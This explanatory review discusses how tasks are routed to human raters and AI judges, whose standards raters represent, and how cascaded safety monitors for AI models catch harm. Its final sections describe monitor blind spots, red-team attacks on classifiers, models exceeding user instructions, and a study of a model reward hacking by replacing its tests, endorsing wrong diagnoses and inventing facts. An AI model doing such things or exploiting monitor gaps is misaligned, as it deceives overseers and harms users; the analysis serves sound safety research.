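3. Calculate a price x for each type of task. The prices are the ones that minimise γ·Σbᵢxᵢ + Σ max(ûᵢ − xᵢ), where bᵢ is the number of times type i should be done, the second sum runs over the trial arrivals, and the maximum is over types.
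4. Give every later arrival the type with the highest û − x among those that still have places left.

The prices stop the system from wasting experts on easy tasks. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.90 on hard ones, a novice scores 0.90 and 0.50, and there is one task of each type. A greedy rule that gives the expert the task they score highest on leaves the hard task to the novice, for a total of 1.45. With a price of 0.2 on the easy task and none on the hard one, the expert prefers the hard task (0.90 against 0.75) and the novice prefers the easy one (0.70 against 0.50). The total score rises to 1.80.

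Ho and Vaughan prove that, with high probability, the method achieves at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2ε) of the best possible total, where ε is an upper bound on the relative error in the skill estimates. If γ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 81%. The proof requires workers to arrive in random order, and ε is small only if they return often enough for the system to estimate their skills. If every worker came only once, the assignments would be effectively random.

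The method also needs the requester to check the quality of work quickly and accurately. Ho and Vaughan say this is realistic for tasks such as finding a business's web address. It is much less realistic for rating medical advice, because a requester who could check every rating would have little need for the raters.

In the experiments, 612 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted pictures of ellipses into two groups. The researchers created "skills" by showing different workers examples that drew attention to length, colour or angle. Every worker did all eight kinds of task each time, so the researchers could replay the data under different assignment rules. When the tasks were easy, medium and hard, greedy rules did better at first. But they used up the easy tasks, which left hard ones for workers who could not do them, and the Dual Task Assigner finished ahead. Its advantage was small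 when each type of task needed a different skill.

These were good conditions for learning about workers. Bonuses encouraged people to return, and 53 workers did more than half of all the work. Another 268 came only once.

The Dual Task Assigner maximises total value, which can conflict with protecting the worst-served topic. Suppose one worker scores 1.00 on everyday questions and 0.70 on medical ones, while another scores 0.60 and 0.50. Assigning the better worker to the medical question gives a total of 1.30, while assigning them to the everyday question gives 1.50. The method would aim for 1.50, so the medical question would go to the worker who scores 0.50 on it rather than the one who scores 0.70. The budgets ensure that every type gets its full number of answers, but a requester who also wanted a minimum quality would have to add that as a constraint. The published results give only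 totals, so they don't show how well workers did on the hard tasks.

### BBTA

Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama's method, BBTA (bandit-based task assignment), doesn't need anyone to check the work. It handles yes-or-no items whose topics are known, and each answer costs one unit of a fixed budget. The method assumes nothing about how workers produce their answers, except that most of them do reasonably well. It works like this:

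1. Choose a few items from each topic (often just one) and have every worker answer them. For each topic, count how often each worker disagrees with the majority. This count is the worker's loss.
2. From the remaining items, pick the one where the weighted vote is closest, or where there are no answers yet.
3. Give each worker the weight e^(−ηL), where L is their loss on that item's topic and η is a learning rate that falls over time. Draw a worker at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
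4. Add the new answer and recalculate the weighted vote. If the worker disagrees with it, increase their loss by 1 divided by the chance they had of being drawn.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Dividing each loss by the worker's chance of being drawn corrects for the system collecting more answers from workers it is already more likely to draw. Because the system tracks losses separately for each topic, Ana's record on everyday questions would not raise her chance of being drawn for medical ones.

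The guarantee concerns regret, meaning how much more loss the system accumulates than it would by always asking the best worker for each topic. With S topics, K workers and T₂ answers after the first step, the main term of the bound is

2 √(T₂ S K ln K)

This bound grows more slowly than the number of answers, so the average regret per answer shrinks toward zero, but very slowly. One of the experiments had four topics, 40 workers and 8,375 answers after the first step, which gives a bound of about 4,450, or more than one extra disagreement for every two answers. For a single topic, the bound per answer is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers on that topic, so it is ten times as large for a topic with a hundredth as many answers as another.

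A deeper problem is that loss measures disagreement with the vote, which can be wrong. If three workers understand a topic and the other 37 share a misconception, those three will accumulate losses and the system will gradually stop asking them. LASER and BayesianRouter have a similar bias toward reward models that agree with the policy.

Most of the experiments used simulated workers. BBTA beat the other methods in all six comparisons where workers guessed or were mostly wrong on some topics. Where workers were right at least 60% of the time on every topic, nearly all the methods did well. BBTA also did best on a real set of 204 questions, half about sports and half about makeup and cooking, although an algorithm had filled in the answers that the 42 workers never gave. The results are pooled over topics, which fits the method's stated objective of average accuracy.

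Choosing the most contested item gives difficult topics some protection, but it doesn't help when workers confidently agree on the wrong answer. In tests reported in *Task Selection for Bandit-Based Task Assignment in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2015), this rule did worse in many cases than picking items at random. One likely reason is that an item with evenly split answers can keep using up the budget. A rule that also favoured items with few answers did better.

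Zhang and Sugiyama also tried favouring common topics by multiplying each item's priority by its topic's share of all items, raised to a power β. At larger values of β, some items never reached any worker. They treated those runs as failed assignments and calculated no accuracy for them. The unanswered items were presumably in the smaller topics, so a push system can also leave items without an evaluator if it prioritises common topics.

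### Telling raters not to skip

Many systems assign items to raters but let them refuse some. Google changed its rule on refusals in December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic rate answers from Google's Gemini models. The old guidelines told them to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new version read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

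One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports whether skipped prompts reached such a person.

Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

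Partial ratings can be worth collecting, because a rater who knows no cardiology can still notice that an answer ignores the question, contradicts itself or is unreadable. If raters skip most specialised prompts and no specialist rates them, the overall score describes only the easier prompts. A note about missing expertise also shows the operator where specialists are needed, which an unexplained skip may not.

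But this works only if the operator keeps the parts separate. A rater who scores the formatting and leaves accuracy blank does no harm, since methods like Dawid–Skene can handle missing answers. If the form asks for one overall score, that score may reflect good formatting rather than medical accuracy. A model with one table per rater would then give it as much weight as the rater's scores on everyday prompts. Neither outlet describes the form or how Google combines the scores, so it is hard to tell how much the change mattered. Google says the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, which makes it less likely that they were used to train Gemini, but they could still have influenced it if staff used them to choose between versions.

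### What experts notice and what they miss

A clean test of how much is lost when non-experts rate specialised answers would have experts and lay people rate answers to the same questions, and not every study does this. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Every rater scored all 90 answers without knowing which model had written each one.

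However, the physicians and lay people answered different questions. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Any gap between their scores could therefore come from the questions rather than expertise. Two groups can also disagree because they value different things, which is a separate problem from skill.

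Lay raters may miss the same problems that AI judges miss. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay users agreed with an AI judge 80% of the time on answers about dietetics and mental health, significantly more often than specialists in those fields did. Telling the judge to act as an expert reduced its agreement with lay users to 76% and increased its agreement with the specialists. An operator who checked an AI judge against lay raters could overestimate how well it judges.

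Lay people are the right raters for some qualities. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) tested simplified answers about diabetes on ten people. For ease of understanding, the average rating was 4.78 out of 5 from people without a medical background and 3.50 from people with one. Trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.02 and 4.00. The study provides little evidence that experts are poor judges of what patients find clear, because the overall average for ease of understanding, 4.76, is so close to the non-medical average that people with a medical background can have supplied very few of the 49 ratings.

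Expertise doesn't always make a difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared three human coders with the experts who had originally labelled texts for three studies. The coders disagreed with the experts no more than they disagreed with one another. Their task, though, was to sort texts into categories, not to check whether specialised advice was correct. On texts that divided the AI models, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60%.

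Experts also disagree about AI answers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate 60 emotional-support replies for three qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on reframing and only 0.40 on endorsement, all with wide margins of error. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gave three communication experts the same questions and scales as crowd workers, which makes the comparison between the groups fairer. The experts, who made 1,050 judgements each, mostly agreed, but the researchers concluded from the remaining disagreements that expert ratings should not be treated as the truth when evaluating a model.

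*DeepFact* (2026) matched experts to material very closely, yet the experts were right on only 60.8% of claims with known answers. PhD-level specialists proposed research questions in fields where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote reports on those questions, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The specialists knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The researchers deliberately picked important and risky claims, so accuracy on ordinary ones may well be higher.

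A panel of specialists might catch more of these errors, but *DeepFact* describes this as impractical because expertise is so fragmented. It is often possible to find one person who has published on a narrow question, but much harder to find three who could check each other's answers. Unless several specialists judge the same items, a Dawid–Skene model cannot estimate how reliable any of them is.

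## Raters whose standards differ from those of the people affected

Dawid–Skene models assume that every item has a right answer. That assumption suits medical questions, but not whether a joke about a minority is offensive, because there is no answer key and two people who understand the joke equally well can still disagree. A Dawid–Skene model would assign a high error rate to raters who hold the less common standard and give their ratings less weight.

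The same data can contain both factual mistakes and differences of standard. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed, meaning that they use them among themselves in friendship or pride. One post used a British word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective API, a public tool that scores comments for toxicity, mistakenly gave the post a high score for attacking an identity. A person who recognises that a slur is being used in a friendly way and still wants the post removed has understood the post, but applies a different standard from someone who would keep it.

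Some disagreements arise because raters don't know who wrote a post. The raters saw only the text of each post, so they answered once assuming the author belonged to the community and once assuming the author did not. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of raters who would report the post by 0.14 on average when raters assumed the author was an outsider, and by 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Telling raters who wrote a post might settle some disputes without changing anyone's standards.

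The instructions raters receive also affect which standards they apply. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which set one standard for all raters, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for each rater's own view. Under prescriptive guidelines, a rater can be wrong about toxicity because the rating can be checked against the written rule, although someone had to choose that rule.

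### Representative of whom?

A pool of raters is representative of a population on a slice if its average verdict there matches the average verdict that the population would give. If the two averages differ, the pool is unrepresentative. Let S be a group's share of the pool, P its share of the population and m its average verdict on the slice. If the raters are typical of their groups, then

pool average − population average = (S₁ − P₁)m₁ + (S₂ − P₂)m₂ + …

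The gap between the raters' average judgment and that of the people affected is zero if each group makes up the same share of both populations, or if the groups agree with each other. An all-male pool may therefore judge spam just as the people affected would, but judge sexist jokes very differently.

The definition is empty until someone names the population. In *STAR* (2024), testers tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech about particular groups, and raters judged whether it had. Raters from the targeted group said yes in 50% of cases and other raters in 41%. Suppose these are the true averages and the group makes up 13% of the country. The country's average verdict is then

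0.13 × 50% + 0.87 × 41% = 42.2%

A pool with no members of the targeted group would give 41%, which is close to the figure for the whole country but nine points from the group's. A pool made up only of members would match the group's figure but be almost eight points from the country's.

### Three pools, one set of comments

Only 17% of the dialogues in that comparison had raters of both kinds, so part of the nine-point difference may come from the dialogues rather than the raters. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, avoided this problem by giving the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of US raters. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. By design, about a third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, which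 produced 382,500 sets of ratings from hundreds of people.

All the raters were between 18 and 35 and had to answer at least 75% of the questions on a test correctly. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test so that it would not impose a standard on the question they wanted to study.

They compared the pools with ordinal logistic regression, which suits ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. For each cut-off on the scale, the model estimates

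ln(odds of a rating at least this toxic) = a constant for the cut-off + an effect for the pool

The table gives the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds. A number below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control against LGBTQ | Control against African American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
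| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 19.3% toxic. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but threats are rare. If African American raters saw a threat in 1% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 0.7% of comments.

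The averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from that of each of the other pools by at least one point on the four-point scale. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control rater, objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour.

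Chance accounts for some of that 12%. Suppose a comment is so contested that every rater, whatever their group, is equally likely to answer "toxic" or "not toxic". Two sets of five raters would still differ by at least a point 11% of the time. This would happen less often on clearer comments, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 12%, but the paper doesn't compare two sets of raters from the same pool.

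Goyal and colleagues also point out that 71% of the comments with strong disagreement mentioned one of the groups, against about 49% of those where the averages were identical. But about 67% of the whole sample did, so strong disagreement was only slightly more common on those comments than on others.

Every pool judged the same comments, so any systematic difference between the pools' ratings must come from the raters. Their race or sexuality may not be the cause, because the pools may also have differed in politics or education.

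### How much the group explains

Ratings by the same person tend to resemble one another, so a thousand ratings from ten people give much less information about a group than a thousand ratings from a thousand people. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) shows how much this matters in POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness. In a model with a separate baseline for each comment, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding a baseline for each rater barely changed the estimate, to 0.19, but raised the standard error to 0.16. The effect was no longer significant, and neither was any other demographic effect in the model.

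Since the estimate hardly moved, this shows that 262 people are too few to tell whether the groups differ, not that the groups agree. The same problem probably affects Goyal and colleagues' results. They included rater identity numbers in their model, but the test of the whole model has only three degrees of freedom, too few to give each of hundreds of raters a separate baseline, so their margins of error are likely too narrow.

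Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ratings the raters' backgrounds explain. Background explained about 10% or less in ten datasets, even though some recorded attitudes as well as demographics. For offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, background explained 3% of the variation and the text 29%, leaving 68% for individual differences and noise. By comparison, background and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012.

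A difference between groups of raters can matter even when group membership explains little of the variation in individual answers. If half of the raters say yes 50% of the time and the other half 41% of the time, as in *STAR*, group membership explains less than 1% of that variation. An operator can ignore this difference when predicting one rater's answer, but not when estimating a group's average.

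Demographics are a poor guide to how an individual rater will score. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual raters' scores on five tasks. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education helped somewhat, but an identification number for each rater helped much more. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics added almost nothing. The earlier gain came mostly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which let the model identify them individually.

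Differences between groups of raters seem to depend on the content. Maurer and colleagues found no reliable effect of age alone in POPQUORN, but older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words. In another dataset, women gave higher toxicity ratings to posts with slurs related to prostitution.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 6,822 posts, mostly machine-written, that each mention one of eight groups, and had three members of the group and three outsiders rate each post for toxicity. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. That rate alone doesn't show that their standards differ, because if 30% of all people found a post toxic, two random sets of three would reach different majorities 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreement is more informative than its frequency. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members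 to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. An operator therefore can't correct for missing members by simply making the other raters stricter.

### AI judges asked to answer as a group

Telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a group is cheaper than recruiting real members. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this approach in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared each judge's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of each group gave, and measured how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to make the two match.

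When the prompt named no group, the judges' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Models trained to follow instructions were about a fifth of a step further from Black raters than from White ones. Part of this gap arises because each text had fewer Black raters than White ones, and correcting for that shrinks it.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group often moved its ratings further from that group's. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person moved its ratings 0.3 steps further from Black raters' ratings, and telling it to answer as a woman moved them 0.14 steps further from women's. The models apparently exaggerated what they expected of each group. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the average for all raters, but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were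 almost exactly average, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' scores by 0.039.

The harm did not appear for politeness, and models without instruction training generally moved closer to the group they were imitating. Larger models were no better at this, but the largest tested had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) also found that small models given a persona had different biases from the people they were imitating.

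Race may not be the main reason AI judges match some raters better than others. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) found that demographics had inconsistent effects in five datasets of offensive language (*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*). The difficulty of the text, the sensitivity of the rater and the level of agreement within the group explained more than demographics did. Still, an operator with no raters from a group has little reason to trust an AI judge to replace such raters.

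### The case for matched raters

Goyal and colleagues recommend that raters from a group judge comments that refer to it, at least to check whether they see them differently. The argument for sending such comments to them as a rule has five premises:

1. Whether a comment about a group is toxic depends on how it affects people.
2. The comment affects members of the group most, so their judgement should decide.
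3. Members judge such comments differently from other people on average.
4. An ordinary pool has too few members to influence the verdict.
5. The members whom an operator can recruit judge much as the rest of the group would.

Goyal and colleagues define a toxic comment by its effect, as one "likely to make people leave a discussion", but the definition doesn't say which people. Members of an affected group are also scarce in ordinary rater pools. African Americans were 13.4% of the US population at the time of the study, so five raters drawn at random would include no African Americans 49% of the time and a majority of them only 2% of the time.

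The evidence that members judge differently is weaker. Differences appear for some groups and some content, and they are usually small. *STAR* argues that giving priority to the people most directly affected makes the assessment legitimate, which would be a reason to match raters even if the verdicts stayed the same.

The most doubtful premise is that recruited members speak for their group. Chance and colleagues asked raters whether they would report a post if its author belonged to their community. Agreement within each community was between 0.17 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected from random answers. The study had only 21 participants, recruited through networks of AI researchers. But if views vary this much even among people with similar jobs, three matched raters could easily give a different verdict from the next three. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*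 (2023) warns against assuming that individuals follow their group's average. Low agreement is a reason to use more raters and to avoid treating one member as a spokesperson, but not to prefer outsiders, who may disagree just as much.

Matching also concentrates unpleasant work on the people it selects. If LGBTQ people make up 4.5% of a platform's raters, they make 4.5% of the judgements on posts about LGBTQ people under random assignment and all of them under matching, about 22 times as many. Goyal and colleagues tried to limit the harm by choosing only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored as probably toxic, and by offering raters a chatroom for support. A platform can't limit the share of toxic comments in a live moderation queue this way. Of the 54 people who volunteered for Chance and colleagues' study, 21 finished, though not all of the others will have left because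 of the content.

Removing a post also affects its author and readers, and a post may mention several groups. When Goyal and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on the African American pool's ratings, it was better than the control pool's detector at recognising harmless comments with the word "muslim", but worse with "gay" and "queer". Sending every comment about identity to one minority's raters could therefore lead to worse judgements for another minority. In *STAR*, an arbitrator resolves disagreements by reading both raters' reasons and writing a decision, which takes other views into account but requires a third judgement.

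The rule that assigns posts to raters has to identify which group a post is about. In *STAR*, group members and outsiders often disagreed when a dialogue only alluded to the group. A rule that searches for the group's name would miss many of these cases, where matching raters to the group would help most.

### Reweighting, dedicated pools and separate reports

Reweighting keeps the existing raters but changes how much each one counts. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow the method from opinion polling. Each rater gets the weight

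weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

If a group is half of the population but only a third of the pool, its members get a weight of 1.5 and everyone else gets 0.75. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 2 and 1, so the researchers include each rating from the underrepresented group twice in the training data.

One test of reweighting used 3,000 tweets and two simulated types of rater, one quicker to see offence than the other. For offensive language, reweighting brought the trained model's probabilities about as close to the population's views as a balanced pool of raters did, but made no clear difference to the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. For hate speech, which was rarer, the benefit was unclear except on contested tweets.

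Giving a rating more weight adds no information, however. Suppose a pool of 100 has two members of the affected group, and the operator wants the group to count for half of the average. Each member then gets a weight of 25 and everyone else about 0.5, and the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over eight equally weighted people. If the pool has no members of the group, weighting cannot help.

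A dedicated pool solves that shortage, and it is the only one of these remedies that brings in new people. It costs more and exposes its members to more abuse. If nobody else sees the same items, it is also impossible to compare how harshly its members rate with how harshly other pools do.

Reporting verdicts separately for each group avoids having to choose one population in advance. Suvarna and colleagues report that existing detection tools were right 63.6% of the time on average, where "right" means agreeing with members of the targeted group. A second figure for agreement with outsiders would show whether the tools match outsiders' judgments better. Often these separate figures can't be produced afterwards. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 hate-speech datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, give no information about the raters' demographics, and that most datasets combine the ratings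 into a single label.

Reports need enough raters in each group to be meaningful, and collecting personal details raises privacy concerns. But they need only a sample of the traffic, so it makes sense to start with them. An operator could have several groups judge the same sample, and pay for a dedicated pool only for slices where one group's verdicts consistently differ from the others'. The platform must still either remove a post or leave it up, so someone has to decide whose verdict counts when the groups disagree.

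## Monitors and moderators that each see part of the traffic

A rater's standards matter only for the posts that reach the rater. On a large live service, most content never reaches a person or even a capable AI monitor, because checking everything carefully would cost too much. The two main workarounds are cascades and routing. In a cascade, a cheap check screens everything and passes suspicious content to a stronger, more expensive monitor. In routing, each monitor or team is assigned part of the content, such as a language or a subject.

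Cascades are older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about monitoring Google's AI models, credits Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images. Their first layer used little computation to discard the vast majority of image regions that contained nothing of interest, leaving the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

### What a cascade can catch

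Recall is the share of harmful items that an evaluator catches, or 1 minus its false acceptance rate. A cascade catches a harmful item only if the first stage passes it on and the second stage then flags it, so

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of all harmful items that the first stage passes on, and r₂ is the share of those passed-on items that the second stage catches. If there are 1,000 harmful items, r₁ is 95% and r₂ is 90%, the first stage passes on 950 and the second catches 855 of those. The cascade's recall is therefore 85.5%, lower than that of either stage.

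A perfect second stage would catch all 950 but none of the other 50, because it never receives them, so the cascade's recall can't exceed r₁. In this example the second stage loses more items than the first (95 against 50), so it is the better one to improve first. But its mistakes are also easier to find, and an operator who studies only escalated traffic will never find the 50 items the first stage dropped.

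In the formula, r₂ must be measured on the items that the first stage passes on. Suppose the operator instead tests the second stage by itself on all 1,000 items, and it catches 900. The cascade's recall is then 90% if the second stage misses all 50 items that the first stage drops, 85% if it catches all 50, and otherwise somewhere in between. So it helps if the two stages of a cascade miss the same items. When each safeguard can block an item on its own, it helps if they miss different items, because an item gets through only if all of them miss it.

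An r₁ of 95% can also conceal low recall on part of the traffic. Suppose 95% of the harmful items are in English, and the first stage sends the second stage 97% of those but only 60% of the harmful items in other languages. Its overall recall is still about 95%. If the second stage catches 90% of what it receives in any language, the cascade catches 87% of the harmful items in English and 54% of the rest. A perfect second stage would raise those figures to 97% and 60%, widening the gap between English and other languages.

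### The monitors around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI runs a cascade of monitors on all conversations with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers first check whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Some use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Others are updated versions of older topic classifiers. If any classifier flags the content, a reasoning model compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high.

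Escalating an item when any one classifier flags it is a sensible way to raise r₁. If one classifier catches 95% of harmful items, another catches 80%, and their misses are independent, together they escalate 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 99% of harmful items. If the weaker one misses everything that the stronger one misses, they still escalate only 95%. In both cases, more harmless traffic goes to the resource-intensive second stage.

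This cascade is also a form of routing, because a conversation about any other subject goes no further than the topic check and is left to the model's own training and OpenAI's other safeguards. One advantage is that sorting by topic is easier than judging danger. A small classifier can recognise virology without having to distinguish dangerous virology from the rest.

OpenAI also deliberately varies how strict its safeguards are by account, so two people making the same request can face different standards. Vetted researchers get a more permissive configuration, while accounts that look risky get a model that refuses a wider range of requests.

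OpenAI now tests the two stages together, so it doesn't have to multiply separate figures. Its test cases include borderline conversations from real traffic, cases found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet seen in use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran an outside test of the model with its safeguards. The combination refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't give the monitor's recall. The answers to the remaining 17% of requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse are also not all equally dangerous.

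A separate monitor checks for signs that the model is exceeding a user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, the Responses API, but not another, the Chat Completions API. OpenAI says it left out Chat Completions because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there, which presumably limits what it could do. For some requests through the Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation or connect one request to the next. Recall on those requests overstates the protection, because a detected action can still go ahead.

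### What other deployments report

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives one recall figure for a set of safeguards as a whole. The safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, on six tasks that stand in for novel biological threats. OpenAI calls this an early result and is adding more scenarios, so the figure covers those six tasks rather than biological misuse in general.

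Anthropic's cascade looks for harm from the start instead of sorting by topic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two versions, both aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier version, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one that costs three times as much to run. If running the larger classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

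1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

and the supposedly cheap first stage accounts for 77% of that.

In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it calculates a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already produced. The researchers ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they only lead to a second check.

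Cunningham and colleagues don't give r₁ for either version. For the earlier one, they set the threshold so that the small classifier flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. The nearest figure for a probe comes from about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought dangerous information. With the best probe as the only safeguard, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This isn't quite a miss rate, since an attack can also fail because the model's answer is harmless. The test also used a threshold chosen to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic should miss fewer attacks of the same kind.

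The production probe also keeps a vote after it escalates an exchange:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores some type of harmful request one point too low, the classifier has to score it about 1.2 points higher to compensate. A blind spot in the probe can keep a request from reaching the second stage, and it can also lower the final score of a request that does get there. Combining the scores still helps on average. On the red-teaming data, a probe and a classifier together did substantially better than either alone, apparently because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

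Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts against the whole system. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is good evidence that the system resists determined attackers on this subject, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary harmful requests the system would catch.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives figures for each stage of a two-stage biology monitor. Precision in this table is the share of a stage's flags that were correct.

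| Stage | What it had to recognise | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous help among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the recalls gives 80.4%, but this only illustrates the formula, because the stages had different tests. Most biology conversations are harmless, so the topic classifier's 96% recall may not hold for the dangerous ones. The reasoning monitor's test was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of plainly dangerous requests. OpenAI had measured both stages for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5.

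The monitor's measured recall depends heavily on the choice of test cases. OpenAI also reviewed 60 examples of successful attacks on GPT-5 itself, ten from each of six groups. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI decided that the other two had not produced harmful answers after all, so recall on that sample was 100%.

### Equal false alarm rates, unequal protection

An operator with several monitors might try to treat all parts of the traffic alike by setting each monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless items, say 5%. This spreads the burden on innocent users evenly, but some monitors may still catch more harm than others.

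The false alarm rate depends only on how a monitor scores harmless items, while recall depends on how it scores harmful ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the average harmful item scores d standard deviations above the average harmless one. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms,

recall = Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Recall is 26% if d is 1, 64% if d is 2 and 91% if d is 3. All three monitors would look identical to someone who checked only their false alarm rates.

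Real judges show differences of this size. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on three tasks where it could cheat. It could replace the tests that checked its code, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in medical chat, or pad biographies with invented facts. AI judges scored responses for cheating from 0 to 10. The researchers set a separate threshold for each judge on each task, aiming for 5% false alarms, and measured the results before using the judges in training.

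| Task | Judge | False alarm rate | Cheating caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Coding | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 84.2% |
| Coding | Qwen3 235B | 3.5% | 67.3% |
| Coding | GLM 5.1 | 4.2% | 67.0% |
| Medical chat | Qwen3 235B | 3.2% | 14.1% |
| Biography | Qwen3 235B | 25.4% | 29.4% |

Qwen3 235B caught 67% of the cheating in coding and 14% in medical chat, with almost the same false alarm rate in both. A likely reason is that replaced tests are visible in the code, whereas spotting undue agreement with a patient requires knowing the right diagnosis. The judge had only the question and the response, not the physician's answer that the researchers used as a reference. Letting it reason before scoring did not change its recall in medical chat.

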